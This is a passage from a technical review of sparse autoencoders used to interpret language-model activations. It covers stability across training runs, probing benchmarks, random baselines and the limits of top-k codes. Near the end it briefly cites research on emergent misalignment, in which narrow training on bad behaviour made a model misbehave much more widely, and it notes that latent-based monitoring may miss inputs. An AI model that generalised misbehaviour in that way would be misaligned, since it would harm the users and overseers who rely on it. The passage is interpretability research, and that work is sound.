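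On Pythia-160M, AbsTopK's overlap of 0.631 means that about 31 of the 40 active latents match between runs, compared with 23 for TopK. The isometry penalty made the autoencoder's own codes less stable, but it raised the overlap from 0.40 to 0.47 when orthogonal matching pursuit computed the codes from the learned dictionaries. For all four designs, the encoders were still more consistent between runs than matching pursuit was.

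The multistep encoder had the lowest error on Pythia-160M, as on the synthetic data, but its atoms and supports were the least similar across runs. Its codes still differed less between runs than TopK's did. With a code distance of 0.30, the roughly 18 active latents that don't match can account for only about 5% of a code's squared length, so the runs differ mostly in weak latents. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, the multistep encoder again reconstructed best and was the least stable of the four.

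### Why better reconstruction came with less stability

Nelson and colleagues infer that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation, because the multistep encoder reconstructs well and so must be expressive enough. They add that the dictionaries may be too small for the data. Low reconstruction error does show that the encoder is expressive enough, but it doesn't show that there is a single best dictionary that training fails to find.

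The synthetic data had an exact solution with 40 active features, and the multistep encoder came close to it. On Pythia-160M, every design left at least 15% of the squared length unexplained. Without an exact solution, many dictionaries may do about equally well, and a more flexible encoder can reconstruct well with more of them. Similarly, in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, matching pursuit reconstructed best but recovered features poorly. The learned matrix S also adds 16.8 million weights to the 3.1 million in W, so two runs can differ in more ways.

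Dictionary size could matter because, as noted at the start, there are probably many more features than the 4,096 latents, so runs may keep different ones. When Song and colleagues trained 80 latents on 800 synthetic features in 20 dimensions, the pairwise MCC was 0.62. The MCC with the true features was 0.74, not far above the roughly 0.65 that a random direction in 20 dimensions would score against the nearest of 800 features.

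The activations may also not be sums of a few fixed directions. Suppose a concept such as the day of the week forms a circle, with activations spread evenly around it. Rotating all the atoms in the circle's plane by the same angle leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. Every run could then reach the lowest possible loss with different atoms, and neither better optimisation nor more data would make them agree. Comparing the final losses of runs that disagree would help separate these explanations. If one run has a clearly higher loss than another, poor optimisation is at least part of the cause. Equal losses could come from ambiguity in the data or from equally good local minima.

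## What dictionaries from language models show

Two runs can disagree because training went wrong or because the activations have no single best dictionary. Either way, it remains open whether the activations are sums of a few fixed directions. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can test predictions of the generating model x = Dz + ε. With enough latents and a suitable k, the error should fall to the level of the noise. The concepts a network uses should have their own latents, and a dictionary from a trained network should differ from one that doesn't depend on what the network learned.

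### The error that width does not remove

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-2 Small and GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their reconstruction error. One term shrinks as a power of the number of latents. A second term depends only on k, so widening the dictionary does not reduce it.

If the generating model holds, a long tail of increasingly rare features would produce the shrinking term, since each new latent would pick up a feature that matters on fewer inputs. The constant term is harder to interpret. It may come from noise, features left out because only k latents can be active, errors from the one-pass encoder, or structure that no sparse sum describes, and the fit alone cannot separate these.

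When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the incomplete reconstructions from their 16-million-latent autoencoder, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

Another check is to look for a bend in the curve of error against sparsity. If every input had exactly 20 active features, all perpendicular and equally strong, each latent from the true dictionary would remove 5% of the input's squared length until k reached 20, and further latents would remove nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a smooth curve with no such bend and treats this as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition.

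The evidence is weak, because a real sparse model could also give a smooth curve. The number of active features may vary between inputs, and their strengths may fall off steeply, as the coefficients do in Vompa's autoencoders on Qwen3-4B. Hedging also lowers the error when k is below the true L0, which flattens the bend further.

### Latents against supervised probes

Gao and colleagues also looked for known concepts. For each of 61 classification tasks, they searched the dictionary for the single latent that best predicted the label. Wider dictionaries generally did better, although the researchers called the measure "quite noisy". The search shows whether a dictionary has a latent related to a concept, but not whether that latent is a better detector than one a researcher could build without the dictionary.

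*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE probes with methods that work on raw activations. Its 113 yes-or-no tasks range from grammar to whether a headline had appeared on a front page. The paper uses activations from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B with publicly released autoencoders. The SAE probe is a logistic regression on the latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. The raw-activation methods include logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

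To avoid choosing methods by their test scores, the study simulated a researcher who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options changed the choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no average gain when there were as few as two training examples or when one class was rare. When some training labels were flipped at random, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

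Even a perfect dictionary would not beat logistic regression on the raw activation when labelled examples are plentiful. A latent's score before selection is a linear function of the activation, so logistic regression can find the same direction if it has enough examples. The dictionary should help when examples are scarce. With 20 labelled examples, a latent that fired at random on half of the inputs would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching every label, so a latent that tracked the concept would stand out among 16,384. The lack of a gain at small sample sizes therefore suggests that, for most of these tasks, no small group of latents tracks the concept cleanly. Some of the concepts, such as front-page headlines, may not be features of the model.

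In a test for the phrase "living room", a single latent scored an AUC of 0.99 (AUC is the probability that a positive example scores higher than a negative one). When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent fired on the English phrase but not on the French one. On the eight datasets where the test inputs differed from the training inputs in ways like this, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

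An earlier Anthropic report found that classifiers built on latents slightly outperformed those built on raw activations, but Kantamneni and colleagues point out that it relied on one dataset and a weak baseline. The report took the largest value of each latent over all the tokens in a text, and did the same with each coordinate of the raw activations, though a single coordinate need not mean anything by itself. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled the latents this way but gave the baselines only the last token, SAE probes won on 19.6% of 60 datasets, compared with 2.2% when both methods used only the last token. A stronger baseline that learns which tokens to attend to reduced this to 8.7%.

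They also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Higher L0 helped more reliably, and dictionary width hardly mattered. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found little gain in their probes on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, where even their best codes beat raw activations by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

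### SAEBench

Probing covers only one use of a dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled eight measures and applied them to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with up to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Besides reconstruction and sparse probing, the measures include:

- automated interpretability, in which one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it and then predicts from the description which other texts will;
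- RAVEL, which edits latents to change one fact the model believes, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that related facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same;
- spurious correlation removal (SCR), which trains a classifier on data where two concepts always occur together, then deletes the latents for the unwanted one;
- targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which deletes the latents for one class and checks that only that class's classifier suffers.

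Better reconstruction did not reliably come with better scores on other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK but did best on five of the eight measures at L0 values between about 40 and 200. For most designs, a wider dictionary improved reconstruction and made latents easier to describe, but it worsened absorption and separated concepts less well. No single L0 suited every measure, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, which is below the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for Gemma-2-2B.

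A year later, Chanin audited six of the measures in the suite and found that two, SCR and TPP, should not be used. When the test deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoders worse. He also built an oracle for synthetic data from the true directions and activations, and its SCR score at the standard setting was lower than those of 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. SCR and TPP are also two of the five measures on which Matryoshka did best. The remaining evidence for that design is its absorption, RAVEL and probing scores, along with its results on synthetic data.

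Noise also affects the other measures. Chanin evaluated one autoencoder five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. The threshold is 0.035 for probing with one latent on SAEBench's original five datasets, and 0.004 for a version with 113 datasets taken from Kantamneni and colleagues' work.

He also trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants clearly from chance, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several others, the best variant was different for each seed. Probing also saturates. On the synthetic data, classifiers with 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every autoencoder, although the autoencoders' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

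### Dictionaries from untrained transformers

A score on a test means little unless something that should fail the test does fail. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 on the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models and four variants. Two variants had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and one of these kept the trained token embeddings. The third was the model before its first training step. The fourth, a control, was the trained model with its input replaced by fresh random noise at every token.

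A language model described 100 sampled latents from each autoencoder, and the descriptions were scored on how well they predicted where the latents fired. The control scored close to chance. The randomised versions of the larger models scored about as well as the trained versions. Reconstruction error and explained variance were also broadly similar.

Such latents need not be illusions. At the input of these models, each activation is the embedding of one token, so a dictionary of embeddings with one active latent describes it exactly. Multiplying by a random matrix W preserves this kind of structure:

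Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Applying a linear map to a sparse sum gives another sparse sum with the same code and new atoms. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that small random networks with nonlinear layers also kept this structure, and seemed to strengthen it. An autoencoder trained on a random transformer may therefore recover real features of the text, even though the transformer has learned nothing.

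Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the randomised models, latents mostly fired on one token or a few, while in the trained model the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features. Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores cannot show that autoencoders capture learned features, not that autoencoders fail to capture them.

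Other measures separate trained from random networks more clearly. Stability across seeds, for example, fell sharply in Gerasimov and colleagues' control on a randomised GPT-2. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines how the latents after a step of computation respond to the latents before it. These responses were always sparser in trained transformers than in randomised ones, even for ordinary autoencoders. Measures that depend on what the network computes seem to be better controls than measures of how easily a person can describe a latent.

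### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues left the model alone and randomised parts of the autoencoder, with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the atoms stay at their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each atom may move, but its cosine with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
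- In the frozen encoder, the encoder rows stay random, and only the thresholds and the atoms learn.

The dictionaries were trained on 500 million tokens, using activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160. Each baseline uses the better of two random starts.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
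|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's summary, that the baselines match trained autoencoders, holds only if one takes the best baseline for each measure, because no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on all of them. In the comparisons with frozen versions, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The gaps are still uncomfortably small for directions that are supposed to be the model's own concepts.

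Korznikov and colleagues added the soft-frozen baseline because they saw a JumpReLU autoencoder reconstruct well before most of its atoms had turned much from their random starting directions. After 5% of the training steps, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. They suspect that training mostly finds good combinations of nearly random atoms. They also calculate that the chance of any atom starting with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so a soft-frozen dictionary almost certainly contains no close match for that feature.

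The constraint is looser than that calculation suggests. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a large step towards a feature. The encoder rows are also free to learn in this baseline, as they are with the frozen decoder. They determine when a latent fires, which is what interpretability and probing depend on, so a latent can detect a concept well while its atom is mostly random.

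Only the frozen encoder fixes the directions that make latents fire, and it did worse. Its single-latent probing score was 0.638, close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues report for probing the coordinates of the raw activation at the same layer. Roughly 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder's average score was 0.90. Learned encoder directions seem to matter, but common measures are poor at showing whether the learned atoms matter too.

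TopK recovered 99.9% of the equally common features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, but on Gemma-2-2B its frozen versions scored close to the trained one. They conclude that its success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setup. Their own results weaken this inference, because if the measures cannot distinguish learned atoms from random ones, similar scores cannot show that TopK failed to learn the true ones.

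### What a small budget of latents cannot represent

Some structure would defeat a top-k rule even with perfect training, because it does not have the form of a few active directions.

**Dense features.** A feature that is active on every input always takes one of the k places. The offset b can absorb its average strength, but a latent still has to represent the variation. With k = 50, ten such features would take a fifth of every code. Developers tend to discourage latents that fire very often, as with the frequency penalty in Gemma Scope 2. If the model has features that common, their variation then has to go into other latents or into the error.

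**Features with several dimensions.** Suppose activations for some concept lie evenly around a circle, and the code can spend only one latent on it. With n atoms spaced evenly around the circle, the average share of the squared length lost is

½ (1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n)),

which is 6.4% for seven atoms. To keep the loss below 5% at every point takes 14 atoms on a circle and at least 79 on the surface of a sphere, and the number keeps growing with each further dimension. The dictionary fills up with latents that each cover a small patch.

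The survey by Shi and colleagues describes the days of the week as lying on a circle. If the activations sit at exactly seven points, seven latents can reconstruct them perfectly, and each latent looks like a clean detector for one day. The order of the days then appears only in the angles between the atoms, so a researcher who reads the latents one at a time will miss it. If two latents can be active at once, three atoms at 120 degrees to one another can reconstruct every point on the circle. They can do this at any rotation, so perfect reconstruction doesn't determine the atoms' directions.

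The guarantees for sparse recovery assume that the error ε is small and unrelated to the features. A trained autoencoder's error depends on the input, since it contains the features that top-k dropped, the effects of wrong picks, and whatever does not fit the sparse model. Even a small error of this kind can matter. Vompa's TopK autoencoder explained 99.9% of the variance on Qwen3-4B, yet replacing activations with its reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.1. Shi and colleagues list this unexplained part, called dark matter, among the documented failures of the method, along with the buildup of errors when reconstructions replace activations in several places. Dark matter may also partly explain why probes on raw activations do better than probes on latents, and why latents from autoencoders with a higher L0 make better probes.

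### The test of "reasoning features"

Many researchers have looked for latents that represent reasoning by comparing a model's activations on step-by-step solutions with its activations on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that a sparse code would tend to pick out something other than reasoning.

Their model of an activation has two parts. One is a cue of strength a along a single direction, such as the one for the word "wait", which recurs in written reasoning. The other is variation of total size b, spread evenly over n directions perpendicular to the cue and to one another. The coordinate along each of these n directions is normally distributed with standard deviation b/√n. The dictionary is ideal, with one atom for the cue and one for each of the n directions, so the scores equal the coordinates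 and top-k keeps the k largest.

No kept coordinate can exceed the largest of all n. The expected square of the largest is at most (b²/n)(2 ln 2n + 2), because the chance that any coordinate's square exceeds s is at most 2n·exp(−sn/2b²), and adding this up over s gives the bound. The expected share of the spread-out variation that survives is therefore at most

(k/n)(2 ln 2n + 2).

For fixed k, the share of the spread-out part that top-k keeps goes to zero as n grows. With n = 2,000 and k = 50, the bound on this share is 46%, and a direct calculation for normal variables gives about 17%. The smallest coordinate that top-k keeps is about 0.05b, so the cue survives in full even if it is only a fifteenth as long as the rest of the activation. With an L1 penalty, the loss of the spread-out part is exponential in n.

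The theorem describes a real weakness of sparse codes, but it depends heavily on the assumption that pieces of reasoning differ by evenly spread normal variation. Such variation has no sparse description in any dictionary, so it lies outside the model x = Dz. If the differences were sums of a few features, a dictionary with the right atoms could keep them. Ma and colleagues present the analysis as motivation for their experiments, not as an account of how autoencoders train.

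The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, including Gemma 3 models with the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders. Each experiment took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. For each latent, it inserted a few of the tokens that most activate it, such as three words or a short phrase, into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

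For the latents that passed, a language model proposed what each one detected, then tried to refute the idea that it detected reasoning. The model wrote text that contained no reasoning but made the latent fire at more than half of its strongest activation. It also took reasoning that had activated the latent and paraphrased it until the activation almost vanished. Of the 248 latents tested this way, none met the paper's definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a worked problem.

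The definition is strict, and an adversary with up to ten attempts can probably find a few such texts for most detectors, including good ones. The count of zero would be more informative alongside results from the same test on a latent known to track its concept. The token experiment is stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning may be spread over many latents, which would fit their theory and make it a mistake to search for single reasoning latents.

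In a small extra test, strengthening each of three candidate latents while Gemma-3-12B answered hard mathematics and science questions left accuracy the same or lowered it, in the worst case from 37.9% to 13.6%.

### Useful without exact recovery

A dictionary can be useful even if its atoms are only roughly right. A supervised probe requires someone to name a concept and collect examples of it, whereas an autoencoder supplies thousands of candidate concepts without labels, and researchers can search these for unexpected ones. A latent used this way needs to be clear enough to suggest a hypothesis, which researchers can test by other methods.

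Kantamneni and colleagues' best example uses a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent in a dictionary of a million seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. Its activations matched the labels only moderately well (AUC 0.76), but many of the mismatched sentences were in fact ungrammatical. When they asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, the majority verdict differed from the official label on 25% of them.

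On sentences whose grammaticality was mislabelled, a single latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was much more accurate than logistic regression on the raw activations. This was probably because the probes with more parameters had learned the labelling errors. Across all the sentences, the methods were about equally accurate. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression would also have exposed the bad labels, because most of the sentences that were labelled grammatical but that it classified as ungrammatical really were ungrammatical.

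The same happened with a dataset of human and ChatGPT text. A latent with an AUC of 0.82 fired mainly on full stops, which revealed that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in one. Applying the ordinary classifier to a large body of text revealed the same pattern. The latents revealed both patterns first, but a researcher who had thought to look would not have needed them.

Causal experiments also give some support. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work in which removing latents reduced bias in a classifier. In another case they cite, where labelled data were scarce, removing latents worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code. They add that such successes are few and that the baselines vary in rigour. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which latents for whether a model recognises a person or place affected whether it declined to answer or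 made up facts. Results like these only require a latent to influence the right behaviour, which a mixture of several features can do.

A hedged or absorbed latent may fire reliably enough to suggest an idea but still miss inputs that a person would expect it to catch, as the "living room" latent missed French. This matters little for exploration but a great deal for monitoring, where an inactive latent would count as evidence that something is absent.

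### What laboratories have done with them

Google DeepMind's interpretability team drew a similar distinction in practice. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published an update whose title refers to "negative results" for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and a lower priority for research on them. Chanin says its findings echo Kantamneni and colleagues' results on a task relevant to safety. The company did not abandon the tool, though, and nine months later it released Gemma Scope 2 for outside researchers.

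OpenAI's 2025 paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* uses latents to study why training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. It concludes that features resembling personas control the effect. Korznikov and colleagues list the paper among the safety applications. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope in 2026.
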